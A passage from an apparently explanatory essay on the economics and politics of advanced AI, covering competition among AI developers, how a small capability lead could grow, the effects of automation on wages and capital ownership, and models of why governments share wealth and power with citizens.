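*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, 2026) studied sales through OpenRouter, a service that gives firms access to many developers' models. It found that the price of intelligence had fallen roughly a thousandfold and that the leading models and developers changed often. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given test score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score.

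Much of the pressure comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Several companies can offer the same model, so none can charge much more than it costs to run. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than comparable closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer or its partners. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that recent open-weight models can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. They argue that if this continued, it would be disastrous for the leading companies' profit margins.

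Still, many customers pay about ten times as much for a closed model even when a comparable open one is available. An earlier version of the study, by Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), found that most firms use mainly one model, although more had begun to try several. A firm that has built its software around one model may stay with it when a cheaper one appears.

The price of a given ability can also fall without the price of the best AI falling. Competition makes last year's abilities cheap because several companies can now supply them, but the leader still sets the price for whatever only it can do.

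### Can a six-month lead grow?

In a simple example, two developers have equally good staff and the same number of chips, but the follower does everything the leader did exactly six months later. If capability grows at a constant continuous rate of 100% a year, it multiplies by *e*, or about 2.72, every year. Over six months it multiplies by the square root of *e*, so the leader is always about 1.65 times as capable as the follower.

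Now suppose that the growth rate equals the square root of the capability level. A developer at level 4 then grows twice as fast as one at level 1. In the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, this corresponds to a sum of 1.5, where anything above one is enough. A developer that starts at level 1 reaches this level after *t* years:

4 / (2 − *t*)²

The follower is where the leader was half a year earlier, so the leader's capability divided by the follower's is

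((2.5 − *t*) / (2 − *t*))²

The table compares this with steady growth and with a case where growth slows because its rate is one divided by the square root of capability.

| Years since the leader started | Ratio if growth slows | Ratio if growth is steady | Ratio if growth accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 1.65 | 2.25 |
| 1.5 | 1.36 | 1.65 | 4 |
| 1.8 | 1.33 | 1.65 | 12.25 |

After 1.8 years of acceleration, the leader is at level 100 and the follower, still only six months behind, is at about 8. Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar qualitative conclusion, that small gaps in technical skill could become large gaps in capability and power if progress accelerates.

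Customers wouldn't necessarily be worse off than before. The follower's AI is eight times as capable as the one it started with, and if other companies sell equally capable AI, customers could get it cheaply. But nobody would compete with the leader on work that requires a capability level between 8 and 100, so the leader could keep most of the value of that work.

At two years the formula gives infinity, so something must stop the acceleration before then. What happens to the gap depends on what stops it. Suppose a shortage of chips caps the growth rate at 2 a year. The follower reaches the same limit six months after the leader, and from then on the ratio stays at *e* to the power of 2 × 0.5, or about 2.7. If growth slows because new ideas become harder to find, the ratio gradually falls. If capability itself has a ceiling, the follower eventually catches up.

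The two developers in this example also never affect each other. In reality, the follower can learn from the leader, which narrows the gap, and the leader can spend its higher earnings on more chips, which widens it.

### How far behind are the followers?

The best public evidence compares open-weight models with closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the strongest open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The strongest American open-weight model was 177 days behind.

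Other measures mostly give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, or six months if the open-weight model had to outscore the closed one rather than come statistically close. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a lag of about 4.4 months, measured by the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models* found a lag of eight to ten months on tests with secret questions, compared with four to six months on public tests. Developers of open-weight models may be tuning them more heavily to the public tests, which would make the lag on those tests look too short.

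The lag also matters for abilities that give their owner power over others. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured the lag on tasks such as finding and exploiting security flaws. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that a British government institute put the same lag at four to seven months.

This evidence doesn't suggest that the leader is pulling far ahead. Epoch AI's estimate rose from three months to four, but the change is small, and the three-month figure was an average for January 2023 to October 2025. The leader's closest rivals are also closed models, not open-weight ones. According to Mozilla, the top four models on one widely used index in September 2026 were all closed and the next four were open, so the leader's gap over the next developer was probably smaller than its gap over open-weight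 models.

The gap in capability would be a better warning sign of divergence than the lag in months, though. In the accelerating example, the lag stays at six months while the capability ratio rises above 12. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points on its capabilities index. Using Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 4.5 points per doubling of training compute, that gap corresponds to roughly 3.4 times as much compute. If that multiple kept growing while the lag stayed the same, acceleration would be a likely explanation.

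All these comparisons also cover only released models. Epoch AI notes that the leading companies don't always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and Raschka adds that these companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, a public lag of three months means an actual lag of six months.

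### What closes a gap, and what widens it

Followers have the advantage of knowing what is possible. They can study a released model, train their own on its answers, and read what its developers publish. Researchers who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them. An open-weight release gives every other developer a finished model to build on. If improvements get harder to find, the leader faces that difficulty first, while followers can still make easier gains.

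Self-improvement could weaken several of these forces. Once AI does most of the research, fewer people know how the latest model works, and an AI system can't leave for a competitor. If a developer never releases its model, others can't study it or rent it to speed up their own research, as they can with a model on sale. Secrecy doesn't affect diminishing returns, but a self-sustaining acceleration would overcome them.

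The cost of keeping up also reduces the number of companies that can follow the leader. Training costs for frontier models have been rising 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, a company that spends $1 billion training a frontier model today would need about $43 billion to train one three years from now. It has to pay this before it sells anything, and the cost is the same however many people use the model, so a large developer can spread it over many more customers than a small one can.

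Marciniak points out that owners of big cloud-computing businesses have further advantages. They can reserve scarce chips for themselves, build their own models into software that people already use, and give computing credits to smaller developers who then depend on them. Lower running costs, small models and rented computing power make it easier to enter the market, but a company that rents from a competitor is in a weak position if the competitor wants its chips back.

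Scarcity also weakens price competition. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than supply. A developer whose chips are already in full use gains nothing by undercutting its rivals, since it couldn't serve the new customers.

Scarce chips also force a developer to choose between running AI for customers and running it for itself. An hour of AI research might be worth more to the company than a customer would pay for that hour, especially if the research improves the next model. OpenAI's use of coding AI for research has already grown very quickly.

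Later, the developer might keep its best model for other kinds of work. For example, it could design and patent drugs itself instead of selling AI to drug companies, and charge as much as patients or their insurers will pay. Customers would still benefit from the new drugs, but competition between AI developers would hold down prices only if another developer could design equally good ones. This is the most serious threat to sharing the gains through lower prices, because the developer wouldn't need a monopoly in AI; a lead of a few months might be enough to get the patents.

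### Does racing make companies less willing to share?

Competition lowers prices, but it may also discourage gifts. In the economic feedback loop, revenue pays for chips, so a company that gives money away has less to reinvest than its rivals. Suppose two companies each double their computing capacity every year by reinvesting all their profits. If one starts giving away a tenth of its profits, its capacity grows by 90% a year instead of 100%, and after five years its rival has 1.3 times as much capacity. If it gives away half, the rival has 4.2 times as much.

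Acceleration makes the penalty larger. With the accelerating growth in the earlier example, a company one month behind an otherwise identical rival would be half as capable after 1.8 years. A manager who believes this could decide against a donation without being greedy, and sincerely plan to give the money away after winning.

This argument follows from the loop, but economists don't seem to have measured how strongly it affects real companies. It also applies mainly to gifts of cash. If the founders give a tenth of their shares to a public fund, they become poorer but the company has as many chips as before. Low prices and free services also differ from cash gifts because they can win customers from a rival. A company that gives away cash might be able to replace it with money from investors, although investors would probably prefer the rival that keeps its profits.

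A rule that binds every company removes the disadvantage. If both companies have to give away a tenth of their profits, both grow by 90% a year and neither falls behind. A company could therefore, without hypocrisy, refuse to share voluntarily but support a law requiring every company to share.

However, the rule has to cover every serious competitor. If it applies in only one country, lawmakers there may worry about foreign developers just as a manager worries about a rival company. Equal percentages can also have unequal effects, because a company with a profitable advertising or cloud business can replace the money more easily than one that sells only AI.

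A binding rule on sharing profits matters most where competition has failed. When developers compete strongly, they have little profit to give away, but their customers already benefit from lower prices. A developer far ahead of its rivals makes large profits and faces no pressure to cut prices, so others would get a share only if it chose to give them one or a state taxed the profits.

Competition could pass on most of the gains if several independent developers stayed close to the leader in capability, not just in time. They would also have to sell their best models and have enough chips to take customers from one another, and the businesses that buy AI would have to compete too. Even then, people benefit from lower prices only if they have money to spend, and most people get that money from wages.

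## What would happen to wages and to the ownership of capital?

In the earlier example of a village with a new machine, wages rose while the labour share fell. Advanced AI could push the labour share much lower. Suppose total income grows from 100 to 2,000 while the labour share falls from 60% to 5%. Total wages rise from 60 to 100, and the income of capital owners rises from 40 to 1,900. Workers earn two thirds more, but the owners, who used to earn less than the workers, now earn 19 times as much as they do.

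In this example the labour share falls to a twelfth of its old level, so wages rise only if total income grows more than twelvefold. If it grows tenfold, to 1,000, wages fall to 50. Most economists who model advanced AI expect the labour share to fall if machines can do everything. They disagree more about wages, and much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what would stay scarce.

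### Why machines have raised wages so far

In 2017 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modeled the economy as many tasks that machines take over one by one. As in Tadepalli's model of AI research, the tasks complement each other. For example, a restaurant whose robots can cook 1,000 meals an hour can still serve only as many guests as its waiters can look after. Cooking becomes cheap, so most of the bill goes to the waiters.

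Automation therefore takes tasks away from workers but makes the remaining ones more valuable, and these effects can balance for a very long time. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) simulates a similar economy in which machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year. Output grows by about 2% a year and wages almost keep pace, much as they have in rich countries over the past century. After 69 years, people still do half the tasks they do now.

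The result requires that there is always another task machines can't do yet. In 2019 Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz examined AI that replaces workers outright. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, credits them with showing that the effects on pay and inequality depend on how easily one input can replace another and on how governments respond. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, expresses the basic idea in one equation:

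output = *A* × *F*(*K*, *L* + *M*)

*A* is the level of technology, *K* is traditional capital such as buildings, *L* is human workers, *M* is machines that can do whatever people do, and *F* describes how the inputs combine. Because *L* and *M* are added together, an extra machine has the same effect as an extra worker.

If a town with ten bakers and ten ovens added ten baking robots, it would have more workers than ovens. Bakers' pay would fall, and oven owners could charge more for the use of their ovens. That would make it worthwhile to build more ovens, and once there were twenty, pay could recover. But if the town had no room for more ovens, the bakers would stay poorer and the owners of the existing sites would keep the gain.

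### A rise, then a collapse

Korinek and Suh combine the two approaches. In their model, people can do every task, and machines can do every task below a level of difficulty that keeps rising. The table applies their formula to an invented economy with four machines for every worker. One machine does as much of an automated task as one person, and a worker without machines produces 1 unit of output.

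| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Earnings per machine | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 100% |
| 40% | 2.5 | 2.25 | 0.06 | 90% |
| 60% | 4.0 | 2.56 | 0.36 | 64% |
| 70% | 4.7 | 1.99 | 0.68 | 42% |
| 80% or more | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 20% |

At first automation helps workers greatly, because it puts plentiful machines to work and lets people concentrate on what only they can do. Wages peak when machines can do about 55% of the tasks. By 80%, a fifth of the tasks still need people, but that is so little work that people are no longer scarcer than machines, and a worker earns exactly what a machine earns. Output has grown by a quarter since the 60% row, but the wage has fallen by more than half, to what workers would earn if machines didn't exist.

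More machines can reverse the fall in wages. If their number quadruples to 16 per worker while a fifth of the tasks still need people, the wage rises to 6.25. If no task needs people, the wage stays at 1 however many machines there are. Wages therefore depend on whether automation or investment moves faster. Automation makes workers less scarce, and investment makes them scarcer again as long as some tasks still need them.

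Korinek and Suh simulate this race with several speeds of automation. If machines take over all work within 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. Output then grows by 18% a year. In another scenario, AI quickly automates much of the work but some hard tasks remain. Wages also collapse, but begin to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up. Even in this scenario, workers would need some other income until wages recovered.

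Average wages can also hide large differences between workers. In a version of Korinek and Suh's model where workers differ in skill, a shrinking group that can still do the hardest tasks earns more and more, while everyone else earns what it would cost to have a machine do the same work.

These results hold the level of technology constant, which is an odd assumption for self-improving AI. If automated research made people and machines equally more productive, wages would rise with productivity. In the table, productivity would have to rise 2.56-fold for a fully replaceable worker to earn as much as at the 60% stage. That would take about ten years at 10% growth a year. Korinek and Suh use a proof from a 2023 review by Trammell and Korinek of how advanced AI might affect growth to show that wages could even grow without limit. Ruan says that the review, revised in 2026, also sets out when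 automation would change the labour share.

But a fixed supply of resources such as land or minerals may limit the effect of faster research. When Korinek and Suh add a resource like this that receives a tenth of all income, wages peak after about ten years even though hard tasks always remain. Within 25 years, labor is no longer scarce. The resource limits how many machines are worth building, so investment can no longer stop wages from falling. Korinek and Suh think both automated research and scarce resources are likely to matter, but they don't combine them in one model, so their results don't show which would affect wages more.

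### Pay at the price of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a milder conclusion about wages but not about the labour share. He calls a kind of work a bottleneck if, without more of it, output can keep growing only while the price of that work rises without limit. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, while hospitality may not be. If AI can do any work given enough computing power, and computing power keeps growing, AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, and people may work alongside it or do other things.

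A worker is then worth the cost of the computing power she saves. If an accountant's annual work would take 1,000 hours on a machine that rents for $30 an hour, nobody will pay her much more than $30,000. She can still earn that much, because hiring her frees the machine for other work. Work that AI could do but people still do pays less than the computing would cost, since otherwise companies would automate it.

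Restrepo's formula implies that the effect of better algorithms on pay would depend on which kinds of work they improved, although he doesn't discuss this case. If AI came to need half as much computing for every kind of work, each hour of computing would produce twice as much, and pay would stay the same. If it came to need half as much only for programming, programmers' pay could fall by almost half while everyone else's rose slightly. Rapid progress at only some tasks would therefore be hardest on people whose work resembles those tasks.

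Total wages have a ceiling while computing keeps growing, so labour's share of income tends towards zero. Restrepo's figures suggest that this could take some time. He cites estimates of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for a human brain and about 10²¹ for all the world's computers. Even at the low figure, eight billion brains perform about 8,000 times as many operations as the computers. Computing capacity would have to double 13 times to match them, or 23 times at the high figure. Counting operations is a crude way to compare people with machines.

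The path there depends on what limits automation. If chips are scarce, companies automate gradually and total wages keep rising during the transition. If chips are plentiful but a necessary algorithm is missing, pay for an occupation can drop suddenly when AI learns the last task that only its workers could do.

### Could workers end up worse off?

Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI. Otherwise some of them could move to a place without AI, produce as they used to, and earn the old wage. This argument requires labour and computing to be the only scarce inputs. If farmers in the place without AI needed land that a data centre company also wanted, they would have to outbid the company.

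Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, their reply to Restrepo, are much less sure that workers would gain. They point out that he compares full automation with no automation at all, whereas today's workers already benefit from a lot of machinery. They also cite evidence that wages fall when machines take over the most expert part of a job.

The table shows that the effect of full automation on wages depends on the starting point. Full automation leaves workers with the same wage they would earn with no machines, which agrees with Restrepo's result. But workers at the 60% stage earn 2.56 and would lose more than half of it. They could avoid the loss by moving away with their current machines only if they owned them, because the rent on a machine would have risen from 0.36 to 1.

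Wages can fall because people's pay today includes a premium for being scarcer than machines, and full automation removes that premium. Better technology can make up for the loss, but only if it raises what people can produce and not just what machines can. This seems to me the most useful way to reconcile the two models, and it is less reassuring than Restrepo's guarantee.

Thompson and colleagues also doubt that computing will get cheap enough for any of this to happen soon. Ordinary processors improved by 52% a year in 1994–2003 but by only 4% a year in 2015–2018, although the chips that AI uses kept improving for longer. They cite a study that found that, for some computer-vision tasks machines could already do, employing people would still be cheaper than automating for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

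Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives a broader reason for delay. He compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Computers can do certain calculations almost instantly, but people still decide which ones are worth doing. If software makes up 2% of the economy's output, unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2% until something else improved. The largest gains come only once machines have taken over most of the weak links.

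Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) takes the same view of the medium term. The evidence for it is mostly historical. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than workers at the same tasks, so automation has helped mainly by shifting work to machines, which improve faster. According to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, their paper suggests that output would be only 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become noticeable some time after 2100.

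People who do the weak-link tasks should be well paid until those tasks are automated. But calibrating a model to past automation means assuming that AI will automate the remaining tasks at about the same pace as earlier machines did. AI that helps to automate its own development could do so faster, in which case these workers' high pay would end sooner.

### Who would own the machines?

If most income goes to capital, living standards depend on who owns it. Trammell and Patel (2025) argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that inequality would then grow almost without limit unless governments redistributed heavily. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 claim that rich families pull ahead over generations because they save more and earn higher returns.

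Trammell, an economist, and Patel, a podcaster, think Piketty was wrong about the past because inequality caused by the rich accumulating capital used to correct itself. Capital such as hammers needed workers to use it, so when the rich bought more hammers, each hammer earned less and workers became more valuable, which raised wages. In their view, robots that can use the hammers would end this correction, because extra capital would keep earning and wages would no longer rise in response.

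Ownership of capital is already very unequal. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of the publicly traded shares that households hold, the next 9% own another 39%, and the poorer half own 1%. About half of that poorer group's wealth is in property, usually a home. Trammell and Patel expect this property to benefit little from automation, because an ordinary house is of no use in running a robot factory.

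Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is zero if everyone has the same amount and one if a single person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, and the highest recorded for any country is South Africa's 0.63. Trammell and Patel suggest it might reach 0.95 after full automation, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return.

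In practice some people save more than others. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes, and one reinvests 80% of its returns while the other reinvests 40%. After 30 years, the first family is 1.8 times as rich as the second if returns are 5% a year, and 8.5 times as rich if they are 20%. If the rich also have access to better investments, the gap grows even faster. Private companies, whose shares most people can't buy, held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now.

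Trammell and Patel accept that wages might be very high in this world. Their argument is mostly about relative wealth, so a reader who cares only whether everyone has enough may find it less alarming. The inequality becomes more serious if the largest owners can use their wealth to gain power over everyone else.

### Would the gap really keep growing?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disputes that labour's share of income would fall to zero, and criticises the essay for conflating several issues, including how easily machines replace workers and how quickly equipment wears out. Wear can stop capital from growing relative to labour. If each additional robot earns less than the last, investors eventually buy only enough robots to replace those that wear out.

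That is roughly what happens in the version of Korinek and Suh's model with a scarce resource. Workers keep a small share of total income, but each earns only as much as a machine does. Even if inequality stopped growing, that would do little to help people who had already lost most of their pay.

The models measure wages by what they can buy, so their results already include the benefit of cheaper goods. Falling prices could matter more by changing how people spend. If robots made food and furniture almost free, people might spend most of their money on things that only other people can provide, and robot owners would receive a smaller share of it.

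Sport is the clearest example. Thompson and colleagues doubt that computing could replace athletes, because the audience pays to see human effort. Korinek and Suh add "nostalgic jobs", such as priest or judge, that a society might reserve for people even if machines did them well. Restrepo is more sceptical about therapists, asking whether a patient would insist on a human if an AI therapist were as skilled as the world's best and always available.

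Such work could protect the level of pay much more easily than it could protect the labour share. In the economy with an income of 2,000, wages would reach 200, more than three times the original 60, if people spent only 10% of that income on human work. To keep the labour share at 60%, they would have to spend 1,200 on it. On the podcast Empiricrafting, the economist Seth Benzell gave a 71% chance that real wages would be higher a century after AGI than they are today, while his co-host Andrey Fradkin was undecided.

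A government could also limit automation. Korinek and Suh find that a limit could keep wages growing quickly and would at first reduce output only slightly. Eventually, though, the economy would forgo nearly everything it could have produced. By then, it would presumably be cheaper to let the machines work and give people the money.

Inheritance might also break up fortunes. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* notes that large families used to have this effect, since a tycoon with four children would leave each of them a quarter. High returns weaken the effect. At today's returns, the thriftier family's fortune grows 3.2-fold in 30 years, so each of four heirs gets less than the parents started with. At the higher returns, it grows 86-fold, and each heir gets 21 times what the parents started with.

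Although some heirs would waste their money or give it away, if even a few families saved nearly everything and put their wealth in trusts that later generations couldn't spend, those families would end up with most of the capital. Trammell and Patel expect more families to do this, because anyone who lost a fortune could no longer earn another by working. Charitable foundations that spend slowly would also grow.

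All of this assumes that the law continues to protect today's owners. Astral Codex Ten calls it fairly likely that governments would step in, since voters who tolerate billionaires now might not tolerate immortal ones who do no work. AI could also disrupt property rights so much that current wealth would mean little. A reader who commented on Trammell and Patel's essay expects AI systems to end up owning the capital, because they would have far more information than people about which new assets were worth owning. If so, whether people owned anything at all would matter more than inequality between human families.

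### Does capital matter more, or does value move elsewhere?

The writer Rudolf Laine has argued that capital would matter more than ever after AGI, because money could buy talent. Today even very rich investors struggle to hire the best people, who are hard to identify and often want to pursue their own projects. An AI that is an excellent researcher could be copied as many times as the buyer can pay for chips to run it. People without money would lose the chance to rise by being unusually good at something.

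Astral Codex Ten summarises the argument that everyone would have access to about equally good AI investment advice, so everyone would earn the same return and the ranking of people by wealth would stop changing. Trammell and Patel expect the ranking to keep changing in favour of the most patient. Astral Codex Ten gives an extreme example in which money grows a thousandfold in a year. Someone who saved half of a $50,000 universal basic income would soon have $25 million, while a neighbour who saved nothing would still have only the $50,000. People who arrived later might never catch up with the old rich or the early savers.

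One objection to Laine is that value moves to whatever is still scarce. If anyone can rent a brilliant AI researcher, owning one is no great advantage. The money goes instead to people who control the next bottleneck, which might be power stations, building permits or customers' trust. Korinek and Suh describe the same process for chips. Computing earns very high returns while it is scarce, but investors build more until it earns no more than other capital.

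This objection gives good reason to doubt that today's AI shares will keep their lead, but it does less to show that wealth would spread. A new bottleneck helps most people only if many of them own it, or if it is work that they can do. Natural resources are often suggested as the next bottleneck, but their owners currently receive only about 5% of the world's income, according to Trammell and Patel, and that ownership is concentrated too.

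### What can current data show?

So far the evidence on jobs and pay is mixed. Humlum and Vestergaard, in a study included in Ruan's review, found that workers took up chatbots quickly but that their earnings and recorded hours barely changed in the first years. One study links AI to job losses in parts of the United States, while another, which covers the years before chatbots spread, links it to job growth in Europe, mostly in skilled occupations. In customer support, AI raised the productivity of inexperienced staff the most.

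Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* advises scepticism about even the strongest of these findings. Earlier technologies took years or decades to show up in economic data because companies first had to reorganize their work. AI systems also keep improving, so a careful study of last year's models may reveal little about next year's.

Even better statistics would leave a further reason for caution, because the models predict that automation raises wages before it lowers them. Healthy wages in 2026 are therefore compatible with every model here, including the most pessimistic. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten machines per worker and tasks that complement each other strongly, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of the tasks. They then fall by about 85%, and workers would see no warning in their pay until shortly before the collapse.

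Profits are just as hard to interpret. AI companies spend much of their revenue on chips, and high earnings from scarce chips may disappear once factories make enough to meet demand. Trammell and Patel report that capital's share of income has reached 44% in one broad measure of American business, above the 20% to 40% that was usual in rich countries. The rise is smaller for the American economy as a whole, and capital's share can rise for reasons unrelated to AI.

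Returns on capital might be an earlier warning sign than wages. In the table, earnings per machine rise almost sixfold between the 40% and 60% stages, while wages are still going up. Another useful sign would be the gap between pay in each occupation and the cost of the computing that could do the same work. If pay stays well above that cost when computing is plentiful, people must still be doing something that AI can't.

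Workers would receive a large part of the gains through wages only if some essential work still needed people and investment in machines kept ahead of automation for long enough to keep those people scarce. Without such work, wages might still rise, but nearly all of the gains would go to owners of capital. Most households would then share in the gains only if they had acquired substantial capital while they still had wages to save, or if a government made the owners share.

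## Would governments still need to answer to their citizens?

A government could make the owners of AI share with everyone else, but it would need a reason to. Economists and political scientists who model this mostly assume that rulers share only if they need people's work and taxes, can be voted out, or might face a revolt. AI could do the work and generate the tax revenue, so more would depend on votes and the fear of revolt.

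### When would a revolt pay?

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson developed the best-known model of sharing under threat. In his MIT lectures, *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, Acemoglu (2026) explains it with two groups. A small, rich elite governs, and a poor majority can't vote but can revolt. A revolt always succeeds, but it permanently destroys part of the economy, and the poor divide what is left. The poor therefore gain from a revolt if the elite's share of income is larger than the share the revolt would destroy.

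In the earlier example, a country's income grows from 100 to 2,000 coins a year, and the owners' part grows from 40 to 1,900. Suppose the owners are also the elite, and a revolt would destroy half of the economy and give the rest to the poor. Before the growth, a revolt would leave the poor with 50 coins instead of 60, so they put up with the elite. After the growth, it would leave them with 1,000 coins instead of 100, and they would gain from a revolt as long as it destroyed less than 95% of the economy.

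Extreme inequality would thus give an elite more reason to fear a revolt, and so more reason to share. But the model assumes that every revolt succeeds, and AI could make success much less likely. If failed rebels lose everything, a revolt in this richer country is worth trying only if its chance of success is above 10%, because the poor already have 100 and would have 1,000 if they won. The chance might fall below that if surveillance identified organisers before they could gather a crowd, or if armed drones replaced soldiers who might refuse to fire.

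AI could also change how much a revolt destroys. A controller who lost power might be able to erase the models or lock the robots, which would leave the rebels with much less to divide. That threat could deter a revolt without repression if people believed the controller would carry it out.

### Why a promise isn't enough

People can't threaten a revolt all the time. A recession or a lost war may bring them onto the streets, but eventually they go home. An elite that offers them money while they are protesting has no reason to keep paying once they stop, and the poor know this.

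Suppose that a serious threat arises in one year out of ten, and that people value a coin next year at 95% of a coin today. During a threat, the poor compare a payment every year with a payment only in years of threat. Let *b* be the value of next year's coin and *q* the chance of a threat in any year. The occasional payment is worth this fraction of the yearly one:

1 − *b* × (1 − *q*)

With these numbers, the fraction is 14.5%. The poor in the richer country would need another 900 coins a year to be as well off as after a revolt. The elite could pay that every year and still keep 1,000. But if the poor expect to receive money only in years of threat, even getting all 1,900 of the elite's coins in those years is worth just 276 coins a year to them. They revolt, and the elite loses everything because it could not make its promise believable.

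In the model, giving people the vote solves the problem because they can then set taxes themselves after the threat has passed. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that this happened in nineteenth-century Europe. When the British prime minister Earl Grey introduced electoral reform in 1831, after years of riots, he told Parliament that he opposed universal suffrage and wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". More riots preceded the reform of 1867, which raised the number of voters from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. Taxes then rose from 8% of national product to 19% by 1927. The Gini coefficient for incomes in England and Wales fell from 0.63 in 1871 to 0.44 in 1901.

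The model also implies, less obviously, that a constant threat can make the vote unnecessary. If a threat arose in nine years out of ten, paying about 995 coins in those years would satisfy the poor, and the elite could stay in charge. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state while the old elite kept political control.

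Other explanations of the same history lead to different expectations about AI. Some historians think that elites came to believe in wider suffrage, or that rival factions wanted new supporters. Acemoglu's lectures also mention a theory that employers supported the vote because it would bring the educated workers they needed. If fear or the need for workers was decisive, AI could weaken the original reason for sharing power, but values might last longer. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that these other forces played a part, especially in votes for women, a large exception to the revolution theory. Acemoglu says some of the statistical evidence fits that theory, but much work remains.

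The commitment problem still matters in countries where everyone can vote. If people's bargaining power is only temporarily high, a promise of future money is worth little because it can be broken once that power fades, while a transfer of assets or legal power might last. Around 1950, fear of communist revolution led South Korea to redistribute half of its farmland and Taiwan about a quarter. Neither was a democracy, but taking back a million small farms is harder than stopping a payment.

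### When would an elite prefer force?

An elite can also respond to a threat with repression, but it must pay soldiers, and frightened people produce less. The table applies Acemoglu's formulas to an invented country in which the elite is a tenth of the population and a threat arises every second year. People value next year's income at 95% of this year's, and the waste from taxation rises with the square of the tax rate.

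| Elite's share of income | Tax rate that poor voters would choose | Part of the elite's income lost under democracy | Elite prefers repression to democracy if repression costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 33% | 26% | 50% of income |
| 60% | 56% | 49% | 93% of income |
| 95% | 94% | 89% | Any amount |

The elite accepts such expensive repression because it needs to repress only in years when it is threatened, whereas democracy would cost it money every year. AI would move a country down the table by raising the elite's share, and it could also make repression cheaper. In the model, a country becomes democratic only when inequality is moderate, because the poor have little reason to revolt when inequality is low, and the elite would rather fight than hand over the vote when it is very high.

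Existing democracies face a related danger. In the model in *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001), the elite can take power back in a coup. Redistribution gives the elite a motive to do so, so very unequal democracies are less likely to survive. In the invented country, an elite with 95% of the income would have 89% of its income to regain through a coup.

An elite can also regain power without a coup. In a later model by the same two economists, published in 2008, members of the elite can spend money on lobbying, bribery or private force. In the basic version, the elite spends just enough extra under democracy to offset the people's votes, so it gets its preferred policy exactly as often as it did before democracy. Its chances improve when it has fewer members, because each gains more from contributing, and when more money is at stake. A handful of AI companies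 with enormous profits would meet both conditions.

That result is an extreme case. Democracy makes a difference in the model if the law limits what money can buy. The evidence on actual democracies is mixed. Acemoglu and three colleagues found in 2013 that democracies collect more tax than other countries, but that democracy has a much smaller effect on inequality, or none.

### Whose support does a ruler need?

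Selectorate theory is about how many supporters a ruler has to keep happy. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three other political scientists set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the people whose support the leader can't do without. The coalition might be a few hundred officers in a military dictatorship, but it is roughly half of the voters in a two-party democracy.

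Suppose a ruler has $100 million to spend on staying in power. Divided among a coalition of 1,000 people, that is $100,000 each, but among five million it is only $20 each. With the larger coalition, the ruler would win much more support by spending the money on a clean water supply worth $200 to every citizen. On this view, democratic leaders provide water and schools because they need the support of half the country, and bribing that many people is too expensive.

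AI could reduce the number of people a dictator depends on. A dictator who depends on 100,000 police and soldiers today might instead depend on 1,000 people who maintain the machines that replace them, and could make all 1,000 rich without sharing anything with the rest of the country. Those 1,000 would have great power over the dictator at first, much like the last human researchers at an AI company.

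The coalition an elected government needs to stay in power wouldn't shrink just because voters stopped working, since a retired person's vote counts as much as a worker's. It would shrink if the government could ignore an election it had lost. Ignoring a loss currently takes the cooperation of many people, including officials who count votes, judges who rule on disputes and soldiers. Their ability to refuse protects even voters with no economic power, so replacing these people with AI could do more harm to democracy than replacing factory workers.

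### Would AI make states behave like oil states?

Political scientists call a country a "rentier state" if it lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxes on its people. In the 1980s, Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani argued that the government of such a state has less need to listen to its citizens. People who pay little tax make fewer demands about how the government spends money, and the government can buy the loyalty of the army and other powerful groups.

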